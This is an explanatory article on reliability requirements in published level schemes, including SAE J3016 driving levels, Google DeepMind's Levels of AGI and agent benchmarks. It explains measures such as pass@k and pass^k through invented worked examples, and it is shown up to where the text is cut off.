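# Reliability requirements in published definitions of AGI levels and AI agent levels

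## What a reliability requirement is and where a level definition could state one

Published scales of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and of AI agents sort systems into levels, and often define a level with a sentence like "this system can do the work of a skilled adult". AGI here means AI with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as booking a flight or repairing a program. A level definition is the published text that states what a system must be or do to hold a level. A reliability requirement is any condition in that text on how often, or how consistently, the system must succeed.

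The example sentence contains no such condition. To check it against a real system, a reader has to decide who the skilled adult is, how much of that person's work counts, how often the system must get each piece right, whether it must get the same piece right every time, and how much help and how many tries it may have. A definition can specify one of these and leave the rest to the reader. Two people can then disagree about the level from the same test results without either being wrong.

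*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reproduces a five-level hierarchy of agent abilities under the column heading "Minimum Performance Threshold", but none of the five entries includes a number. The first level requires correct use of tools with appropriate arguments, and the third requires recognising that a first approach has failed and changing course. An agent that picks the right tool on 60% of attempts and one that does so on 99.9% could therefore both be said to meet the first threshold. The survey does give numerical thresholds for narrower skills, such as a ratio of necessary to actual actions of at least 0.80.

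### The separate numbers in a level claim

"Skilled adult" names a reference group, the people with whom a definition compares the system. Under a percentile requirement, as in Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, the system must do at least as well as a stated percentage of that group. A percentile is a rank among people, though it is easily mistaken for a success rate. If the median technician finds a certain rare fault three times in ten, a system at the 50th percentile misses it seven times in ten. If the median clerk copies an account number correctly 999 times in 1,000, a system that does so 99% of the time is below the median, even though its success rate is more than three times that of the fault-finding system.

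A percentile therefore implies a success rate only after someone has measured people's performance, and that rate depends on which people were measured. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, a developer that compares a model with humans should state how many took part, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them and how their test differed from the model's. The number of participants matters because a sample of twenty, for example, is too small to locate the 99th percentile.

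The task share is the proportion of all relevant tasks on which the system must meet the standard, and definitions often give it only as "most". Measuring it requires a list of tasks and an estimate of how often each one comes up. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's average is 35%. If the second task makes up three quarters instead, the average is 65%.

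Whether a model "can" do a task depends on the success rate required, meaning the share of attempts that must succeed. Researchers have set this rate very low when that suited their question. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.001, so one right answer in 500 tries might be enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a stricter rule to exclude lucky guesses, counting a task as feasible only if the success probability is above zero by a set margin. These criteria are sensible for studying what training does to a model, but an employer told that a new bookkeeper can reconcile the accounts would expect a much higher success rate.

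A success rate also requires a rule for what counts as a success. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, scores each run and counts 0.75 or higher as a pass. Changing that threshold changes the agents' ranking. The rank correlation with the original ranking (1 means identical) is at least 0.89 for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80, but falls to 0.74 at a threshold of 0.90.

Another property is consistency, the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task under the same conditions have the same outcome. An agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent on it, so a consistency requirement only makes sense alongside a success requirement.

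The last item on the list is the test conditions, which include the number of attempts, the time allowed, any human help, the computing resources of the test machines and the surroundings of the task. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, changing only the computing resources moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work at the command line, by 6 percentage points. A task's surroundings can have a much larger effect. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), adding hazards such as misleading messages and ambiguous error reports to otherwise unchanged tasks lowered the average pass rate of 16 models from 69.5% to 31.3%. A customer could use the lower figure to dispute a level that a developer had claimed using the higher one.

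### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures from AI testing turn repeated attempts into a number. Take one task on which the system's success rate is p, and let it make k attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all k succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

With a single attempt, both equal p, and they diverge as the number of attempts grows. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate that makes three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is about 42%. By the first formula, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

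For a set of tasks, the tester calculates the measure for each task and then averages the results. The order of these two steps matters, as the worked example below shows.

The older measure is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues and used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues point out that such a score is equivalent to having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of the k samples. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples to choose from, it solved 77.5% when the choice was based on the tests, but only 44.5% when it was based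 on the model's own probability for each sample. Most of the gain from repeated sampling therefore depends on having a reliable way to check the answers.

Many users have no test that can pick out a correct attempt, and pass^k comes from a benchmark built around such a case. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer service staff for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's written policy. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the information the customer needs. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits code, where unit tests can verify a solution and extra attempts help to find one, but that a customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly for one customer after another. They therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that all k trials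 of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. In the shop, the best agent at the time, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved about 61% of tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Testers can't know p exactly, so they estimate both measures from a finite number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Milletarì and Kundu explain why raising c/n to the power k instead gives an estimate that is too high on average. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, that simpler method gives about 33%, while the unbiased estimate is about 22%. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials for each.

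### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each average 80% on ten tasks. Agent A solves the same eight tasks every time and never the other two. Agent B solves each task 80% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Five successes out of five (pass^5) | 80% | about 33% |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Tasks with a success rate of 75% or more | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
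| Tasks with a success rate of 90% or more | 8 of 10 | none |

Repetition doesn't change Agent A's results, so eight tasks contribute 1 to each average and two contribute 0. For Agent B, each task contributes 0.8^5 (about 0.33) to pass^5 and 1 − 0.2^5 (about 0.9997) to pass@5.

The last two rows show what can happen when a level definition requires success on "most tasks" but does not specify a success rate per task. If a reader assumes a required rate of 75%, both agents meet the definition and B ranks higher. If the reader assumes 90%, A still meets it, but B does not reach that rate on any task.

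Which agent is more useful depends on the user. Someone who can check results and try again will get nearly everything done with B. Someone who can find out which two tasks A fails can give those to a person and trust A with the rest, which isn't possible with B. Both agents have the same average score, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them, a weakness that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also points out.

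The example also shows why pass^k has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Raising the overall average of 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, which is right for B but far too low for A. Milletarì and Kundu warn that applying these formulas to a pooled average generally produces a different quantity. This shortcut can understate pass^k but never overstate it, because for a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent and highest when the agent solves each task always or never. An average of 80% is therefore compatible with any pass^5 from about 33%, as for B, to 80%, as for A. Anthropic's rule of thumb that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0% holds for agents like B but not for agents like A.

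Most real systems fall somewhere in between. If GPT-4o had solved each shop task in τ-bench 61% of the time, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The measured figure was close to 25%, so much of its success must have come from tasks it solved nearly every time. Among newer models, the pattern varies by type of task. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work with three attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra had equal pass^3 and pass@3 in one category, meaning that it solved each of those tasks either all three times or not at all. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable in that category and steadier in another, and the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5.

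Training can also shift a system along this range. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the model Qwen-3.8-27b with a copy that had gone through further reinforcement learning, using the same 507 business tasks. The average success rate rose in all five business areas, including from 48% to 62% in banking support. But with 20 attempts per task, the two versions had almost the same pass@k. The training probably made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do sometimes, and taught it few new ones. Whether that counts as progress towards a higher level depends on which measure the level definition uses.

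The formulas assume independent attempts, but *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs may share hidden conditions, such as the same prompt template or stored data. For example, an agent might fail only when an outside service is down, which happens one day in five. Its success rate over a year is 80%, but five attempts on the same day will nearly always all succeed or all fail, so a one-day test makes it look perfect or useless. Under such shared conditions, pass^k is higher than p^k, and pass@k is lower than its formula gives.

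The other complication is that most papers report a score from a single run per task, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus. A single run cannot show consistency, because it yields only one success or failure for each task, and the average score it gives is imprecise. Across 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If a level had a pass mark of 80%, a system near the mark could gain or lose the level by chance.

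### What to ask of each scheme

The same questions apply to every published scheme, whatever its vocabulary:

- Does the level describe how well a system performs at all? Some levels rest on design intent, which is what the maker built the system to do. Others are autonomy levels, which describe how much a system does without a person.
- With which people does the definition compare the system, and does it set a percentile?
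- On what share of which tasks must the system meet the standard?
- What success rate must it reach, and does that rate apply to each task or only to the average?
- Must repeated attempts at the same task all succeed, and if so, how many?
- How many attempts, how much time and how much human help may the system have?

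## The SAE driving levels: assigned by design intent, with no performance requirement

SAE J3016, the source of phrases such as "Level 4 robotaxi", sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued it in January 2014. Many AI scales have since followed its pattern, including several scales of agent autonomy and Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which cite it. A driving system's level depends on its design intent, including what the manufacturer leaves to a person, and not on how well the system does its part.

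The April 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* contains no success rate, crash rate or other figure for how often a system must perform correctly. SAE International replaced it in September 2026 with an edition that has new short descriptions of the levels and a new note on safety. Clause numbers below, such as 8.2, refer to the 2021 edition.

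### How a feature gets its level

The levels apply to a car's individual driving features, not to the car as a whole. The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 feature that drives in motorway traffic jams, and Level 4 valet parking. Its level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

To classify a feature, the manufacturer first checks whether it continuously controls steering, speed or both. A feature that controls one is at Level 1, and one that controls both is at least at Level 2. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count because it acts only briefly.

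The level next depends on who watches the road and reacts to what happens there. If the driver must do this, the feature stays at Level 2, however smoothly it steers. If the feature does it, the level is 3 or higher, depending on who takes over when something breaks or when the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. SAE International calls this takeover the fallback. At Level 3, a person handles the fallback and need not supervise the feature, but must respond when it requests help. At Level 4, the feature handles the fallback itself.

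The last question concerns the operational design domain, the conditions the maker designed the feature for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. A feature that needs no person and has no such limits is Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
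| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person on standby | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The first three columns of answers list who is supposed to do the job. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver, and the feature is still Level 1. SAE International notes beside its flow chart for assigning levels that the answers cannot be found by observation. A tester might watch a car complete a thousand trips without help and still not know whether its maker expects someone in the front seat to be ready to take over.

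### Clauses 8.1 to 8.3

Clause 8.1 describes J3016 as a convention for classifying features, with no requirements and no implied judgement about performance. If a feature occasionally depends on a person working remotely to perform the fallback, one may say that it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4 and belongs at Level 3, but not that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

The heading of clause 8.2 describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". According to the clause, no complete set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns one based on its knowledge of the design, development and testing. Poor performance does not automatically change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 if it meets a road it can't drive on. A Level 4 prototype is at Level 4 during road tests, even when a test driver on board has to supervise it and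 intervene.

The word "automatically" leaves open the possibility that a feature could lose its level for poor performance. Clause 8.2 also describes a level as telling users what they can expect of a feature, and a maker whose Level 4 cars stopped dead in traffic every day would have trouble defending that expectation. But the clause sets no threshold at which a feature would lose its level, and it doesn't give anyone else the job of withdrawing it.

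Under clause 8.3, the levels are nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are only names, like bus route numbers. SAE International states that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 and that the numbers imply no ranking in merit or technical sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. The clause also rules out fractional levels, so a Level 3 feature that can bring the car to a safe stop by itself in most but not all conditions is not a "partial" Level 4 feature.

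The levels do have an order, though, so calling them purely nominal goes too far. Each step from 0 to 5 moves some work from the person to the system or removes a limit on where the system operates, and clause 8.14 of the same document describes its categories as providing "a step-wise progression through the levels". The order concerns the division of labour, and clause 8.3 can fairly deny that it is also an order of quality.

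### Fallback, minimal risk and the typical driver

Two parts of J3016 resemble reliability requirements. One is the fallback at Levels 4 and 5, where the feature must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. After a fault in one of its computers, for example, a Level 4 car might switch to a backup, pull onto the shoulder and turn on its hazard lights. Stopping in its lane can also qualify, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

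Clause 8.4 requires a Level 4 feature to be capable of this "whenever needed", and a feature that manages it in only some circumstances is at Level 3. A Level 4 feature differs from a Level 3 feature because its maker designed it to handle every such case and assigned none of them to a person. If it fails in one of them, the failure is a performance deficiency, which doesn't automatically affect the level. Clause 8.2 rules out reading "whenever needed" literally, as a required success rate of 100%.

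The fallback also covers only part of what can go wrong. It begins when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves its intended conditions. If every component works as designed but the car misjudges a cyclist's speed, it may crash without the fallback starting. SAE International also excludes "rare, catastrophic" failures that disable the driving system, such as the loss of both main and backup power. The car may have a separate strategy for stopping where it is, but the taxonomy doesn't cover it. J3016 doesn't quantify "rare", or "reliably" in its definition of a system failure. The closest it comes to a number is at Level 3, where the feature should keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking a person to take over.

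The other candidate is the "typically skilled human driver" at Level 5. The phrase appears in a note to the level's one-sentence definition and in clauses 8.7 and 8.8, but not in the definition itself. A Level 5 feature must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in all road conditions, where such a driver could reasonably drive an ordinary car. SAE International uses this reference group to set the range of tasks. If a typical driver can manage a mountain road in rain, a Level 5 feature must be designed to drive there too, but SAE International doesn't specify how its crash rate on that road should compare with the driver's. The feature may pull over and wait in snow too heavy for such a driver.

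A remote human assistant may also help a Level 4 car, for example by telling it that the object in its lane is an empty bag or by drawing it a new path around roadworks, as long as the car does the driving itself. J3016 doesn't limit how often the assistant may help, so two services at the same level could need very different numbers of staff per car.

### Two Level 4 features with different crash rates

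Suppose two companies run robotaxis in the same city centre, on the same streets and in the same weather. Both designed their cars to drive without supervision and to perform every fallback alone. A third company's cars work in the same area, but by design a remote person takes over on the rare occasions when the system asks. Each fleet drives 5 million miles in a year, with these invented results:

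| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 5 | 100 | 2 |
| Crashes per million miles | 1 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Fallbacks needed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fallbacks completed by the system | 999 | 900 | 990 |
| Fallbacks assigned to a person | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SAE level | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Company B's cars crash 20 times as often as Company A's and fail to complete one in ten fallbacks. Both companies' features are still Level 4, because the level depends on who steers, who watches the road, who performs the fallback and whether the feature is limited to certain conditions, and these are the same for both. Company C's feature has the lowest level of the three, even though its record is the best.

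J3016 gives no basis for choosing how often a feature must succeed at fallbacks to count as "capable" of performing them. A critic could argue that B isn't capable, because it fails 100 fallbacks out of 1,000, and should lose its level, but would then have to choose an acceptable failure rate. Requiring 99% success would exclude only B, while requiring 99.95% would also exclude A. A company that preferred one of these thresholds could not cite the standard to support it.

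The Level 4 label is useful to passengers of both services because it means nobody expects them to watch the road or take the wheel. Someone choosing between A and B would also want the crash figures.

### Why the committee left performance out

SAE International wanted J3016 to provide a shared vocabulary. The document's stated purposes include clarifying the driver's role, helping lawmakers settle the scope of their rules, and providing a framework for technical requirements that others would write. Its guiding principles call for a document that is "descriptive and informative rather than normative". SAE based its levels largely on a set that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013 in a report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added a sixth. A tenth-anniversary report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024),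 likewise says the effort began with common terminology and later expanded to include the roles of people.

Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told Brooke and Visnic in an interview about the 2021 revision that the committee was trying to keep J3016 at a high "Constitution" level, while other SAE task forces worked out definitions consistent with it in specific areas. The interview was published as *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* and also as SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

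Assigning levels by design intent makes sense because people need to know their role the first time they use a feature, before anyone has crash statistics for it. If the level depended on the accident record, a month with many crashes could change a user's role from passenger to supervisor even though the car was the same. A fixed level also gives regulators a stable category for their requirements.

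Safety therefore has to be evaluated under other standards and regulations. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022) provides a framework for evaluating safety on limited-access highways. It takes its definition of an automated driving system from ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016. Governments have also begun to add rules. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026, and China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports a mandatory Chinese standard on their safety. A safety standard or regulation can set an explicit number. Aviation authorities, for example, expect a catastrophic failure condition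 to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

### Higher levels and safer cars

The arrangement works only if people know that the level isn't a safety judgement, and many don't. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a user guide to the standard. In the accompanying post, *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021), he complained that what people say about J3016 is too often inaccurate or misleading, and urged them to go by its text rather than by what they would like it to require. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) warns that J3016 is not a safety standard and is not presented as one, and that a car that meets only the minimum requirements for Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe.

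A higher level need not mean a safer car. If driving software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100, one gets through every 100,000 miles. If the maker adds an automatic fallback for malfunctions and designs the feature for use without supervision, the same software can be at Level 4. With no driver watching, a mistake now gets through every 1,000 miles. To make up for losing the human safeguard, the software would have to make mistakes one-hundredth as often.

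The numbering makes this easy to miss. Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's levels of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* argues that car companies liked the idea of a progression because it suggested that their experience with driver assistance had put them on the right course. But according to the same article, the first vehicle deployed commercially was a slow shuttle with no user controls, which would count as Level 4. Its author takes partial credit for SAE's added statement that the numbers are not an ordering, and calls it "very good, but not enough". The levels are still presented as a ranking. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, describes Level 5 as hard to achieve. That is fair if it means that driving everywhere is hard, but a reader could easily conclude that Waymo's cars are one grade short of the top. Even Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide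 to Vehicle Automation Modes*, introduces the levels by saying that higher numbers indicate more capable technology, contradicting clause 8.3.

The SAE levels mainly reflect an engineer's view of the car, but a driver needs to know who is responsible for what. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Koopman, 2021) therefore proposes a different set of modes for the public, based on responsibility for driving and for safety, and argues that any scheme for consumers should be clear from a single picture. These modes would make people's duties clearer, but they wouldn't show which of two cars crashes less.

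The committee has answered its critics mostly through revisions. When interviewers suggested that working with ISO might ease some of the early criticisms, Wendling replied only, "I hope so." In the 2026 edition, SAE International changed the short descriptions of the levels to make the differences between them easier to understand. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is now automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The scope now includes a note that the document is not a safety standard. The edition keeps the older statement that a role depends on the design and not necessarily on actual performance, and the levels still run from 0 to 5.

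## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: a stated percentile, an open task share and no success rate

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by how well they do tasks compared with people and by how wide a range of tasks they can do. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, a co-founder who had helped popularise the term AGI. They cite the SAE driving levels as a precedent, but they intend their own levels to measure performance rather than design intent, so a higher level means better performance.

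The scheme specifies performance as a percentile. A system that is "Competent" at a task, for example, must do at least as well as half of the adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues don't fix the share of tasks on which a general system must reach that standard. They also give no success rate, error rate or condition on repeated attempts in the fifth and latest version, dated 24 September 2025. The first version appeared in November 2023, and the authors presented another at a machine learning conference in 2024 as *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

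### Performance and generality

Performance in this scheme is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "narrow" system has one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a "general" one covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive abilities, which concern the system's own knowledge and thinking, such as learning new skills.

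| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
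| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold | None |

The examples date from 2023, so they don't show where a current model would stand, but they do show how the two dimensions work. Deep Blue, a chess computer, is at Level 4, while ChatGPT, which can do many things that Deep Blue can't, is at Level 1. This is because Deep Blue only has to be good at chess, while a general system has to reach the standard on most tasks. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" judged chatbots to be Competent at writing short essays and simple code but still Emerging at most other tasks, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall.

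Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso" and later "Exceptional", but its threshold stayed at the 99th percentile. A footnote in the 2025 version discusses the newer name, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) had used in setting out DeepMind's safety plans.

### Which adults count as skilled

Above Level 1, the reference group for each task is adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means literate adults who are fluent in English. A translation program therefore can't be rated Competent at Finnish for outperforming people who know no Finnish.

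People have a skill to different degrees, so the tester has to decide how much of it qualifies someone for the comparison group. If a system is asked to draft a lease and the skill is defined as writing English, the group is nearly every literate English speaker, few of whom have ever drafted a lease. If the skill is defined as legal drafting, the group is mostly lawyers. The same lease could rank well above the median of the first group and near the bottom of the second.

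Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, is at the Expert level because it produces better images than most people are able to draw. This comparison only places DALL-E 2 above the 50th percentile of a group that includes people who cannot draw. A comparison with working illustrators might have given a lower level. Morris and colleagues describe their example ratings as approximations, based on published descriptions and on experience of using the systems, and say that unambiguous ratings will require a standardised benchmark.

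"Levels of AGI" leaves open whether people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. It gives the example of a self-driving car, which would be less informative to compare with a driver who has no modern safety aids than with the drivers it would replace, who have some. If tools are allowed, and the median accountant now makes fewer mistakes by working with an AI assistant, a system that was Competent at accounting last year could lose that level without having changed.

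### How many tasks are "most"

Morris and colleagues describe the required share of tasks in several ways. In their introduction, AGI is a system at least as capable as a human at "most tasks", and their explanation of the levels also requires a minimum performance on most tasks. On testing, they say that a system that passes "the majority" of a future AGI benchmark at some performance level can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have that level of generality. A few lines later they say they expect the necessary share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%.

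Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks and a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 75 of them. If the requirement is to pass most tasks, or a majority, the system is a Competent AGI. But few people would call 75% a very high percentage, and if the pass mark is 90%, the system falls 15 tasks short and remains an Emerging AGI.

The gap can be wider than one level. Suppose the system also reaches the 90th percentile on 55 of those 75 tasks. That is still a majority, so the system is an Expert AGI on the looser reading. If the required share is 70%, it is a Competent AGI, and if the required share is 90%, it is an Emerging AGI. The same test results can therefore produce all three labels, and the scheme's stated percentiles don't determine which one applies.

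*Levels of AGI* discusses a rule that a system must pass at least 90% of the benchmark, but does not commit to that or any other figure, and calls the right figure an open research question. It does not demand 100% because broad but imperfect generality can still have a large impact. We also regard individual people as generally intelligent even though they don't perform consistently across all possible tasks.

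Another sentence seems to set a much stricter test, under which a tester can show that a system isn't an AGI at a given level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system can't adequately perform. Taken literally, this would let a handful of such tasks disqualify a system that passed 95 out of 100. "Levels of AGI" probably means something milder, because it goes on to explain why a majority could be enough. It argues that once testers have looked hard for failures, any that remain undiscovered will be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. On this reading, it matters which 25 tasks the system in the example fails. A Competent AGI could fail 25 obscure puzzles, but perhaps not a task as common as reading a calendar.

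"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether a general system must be able to do certain tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, although it earlier describes metacognitive abilities as "key prerequisites" for generality. A system that passed 95 tasks but couldn't learn anything new would therefore satisfy a 90% rule but violate one of the paper's principles.

Testers are also supposed to keep adding tasks to the benchmark, and those looking for weaknesses will tend to add tasks that current systems fail. If they add 50 tasks that the system fails to the original 100, of which it passed 75, it has passed exactly half and no longer has a majority. The expanded benchmark may well be a better test, but the share then depends partly on how long testers have been adding tasks, and comparing two systems would require testing both on the same edition.

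Later writers have worded the requirement differently. In Shah and colleagues' summary, Level 4 applies to "a wide range" of non-physical tasks, which could mean fewer than most. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes systems at the upper levels as "skilled in any task", which is far stricter than anything in the original.

### Passages about reliability

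The paper discusses reliability several times, most directly in a reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two AI researchers who had argued in 2023 that leading language models were already AGI because they could do so many different things. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but say that it has to come with performance. If a model can write code or do mathematics but is "not reliably correct", they don't consider its generality good enough.

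Morris and colleagues make the same connection when they discuss a definition by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who requires reliability comparable to that of human intelligence. They say his definition covers performance because it includes reliability. Reliability therefore appears to be part of performance, which the percentiles measure. This suggests that a Competent system should be about as reliable as the median skilled adult. They never state this as a rule, and it would leave open how to measure a person's reliability, but it fits their text better than the idea that they forgot about reliability.

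"Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert (Level 3) in theory. The paper says the system fell short of Level 4 because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, or text that was nonsensical or illegible. It doesn't say how often the hands came out wrong or how rare the problem would have to become for the system to reach Level 4. It adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it too hard to write the prompts that produce its best work.

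That makes the level depend on who is using the system, and it should also depend on the number of tries. A user who generates ten images and keeps the best will get far fewer badly drawn hands than an automatic service that publishes the first image it generates. The paper doesn't specify whether an Expert rating should reflect success in at least one of several attempts (pass@k) or the success rate of a single attempt.

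Morris and colleagues predict that reaching Expert AGI will probably reduce some of the dangers of the lower levels, including "incorrect task execution". This is plausible for tasks on which people are ranked by how often they succeed, since someone at the 90th percentile makes fewer mistakes than someone at the median. But the percentile doesn't specify how many mistakes remain. The total may even rise, because people will use a better system more. For example, if the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while use grows from 10,000 jobs to a million, the number of mistakes rises from 1,000 to 10,000.

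Finally, *Levels of AGI* says an AGI benchmark should test two related skills: asking for help when needed, and calibration, which means correctly predicting how well one will do at a task. Good calibration can make an unreliable system much safer to use, but it is separate from a high success rate, since a model that is right 60% of the time and estimates its chance of being right at 60% is perfectly calibrated.

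Asking for help also complicates the counting. An agent might receive 100 requests, attempt 70, get 69 of those right and pass the other 30 to a person. Its success rate is 69% if every request counts and nearly 99% if only its attempts do. An office with staff to handle those 30 would probably be very pleased with the agent, but in an office without such staff it would have failed on 31 of the 100 requests. A tester who wants to place the agent at a percentile has to choose between the two success rates.

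One reason to test self-monitoring separately is that people use it to make up for other weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that monitoring their own work lets people recover from compounding errors, even when they are worse than a machine at the individual subtasks. A comparison that scored only the subtasks would rank the machine too high.

### Two invented examples

The first example assumes that testers rank people by their success rates. Suppose that among adults who know birdsong, the median person identifies a bird correctly 70% of the time, and that among adults who can cook and do arithmetic, the median person converts a recipe from ounces to grams correctly 99% of the time. A system is Competent at each task if it matches those figures, so the word "Competent" stands for a 30% failure rate in one case and a 1% failure rate in the other. Now compare two systems:

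| | Birdsong | Recipe conversion | Mistakes in 100 attempts at each | Competent at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median skilled adult | 70% | 99% | 31 | Both |
| System X | 95% | 95% | 10 | Birdsong only |
| System Y | 72% | 99.2% | About 29 | Both |

System Y has the better claim to the level, although it makes nearly three times as many mistakes as System X. This is partly reasonable, because a cook who is used to correct conversions would notice that System X gets one in twenty wrong, while a birdwatcher expects to be unsure some of the time.

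Percentiles are hard to measure on easy tasks because many people can get a perfect score. In a test of 20 conversions, about 82% of people with a 99% success rate would make no mistakes. A system with a perfect score would tie with all of them, and its percentile would depend on how the tester treats ties. The tester would need to give both the people and the system a far longer test to separate the 50th percentile from the 90th.

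The second example concerns variation between attempts. Suppose a task is scored from 0 to 100, and each adult who can do it gets the same score every time. The median adult scores 70, the adult at the 90th percentile scores 85, and the adult at the 99th scores 95. A system attempts the task ten times, scoring 90 on nine attempts and 0 on the other.

| Score used for the comparison | Value | Level at this task |
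|---|---|---|
| Best attempt | 90 | Expert |
| Median attempt | 90 | Expert |
| Mean of all attempts | 81 | Competent |
| Worst attempt | 0 | Below Competent |

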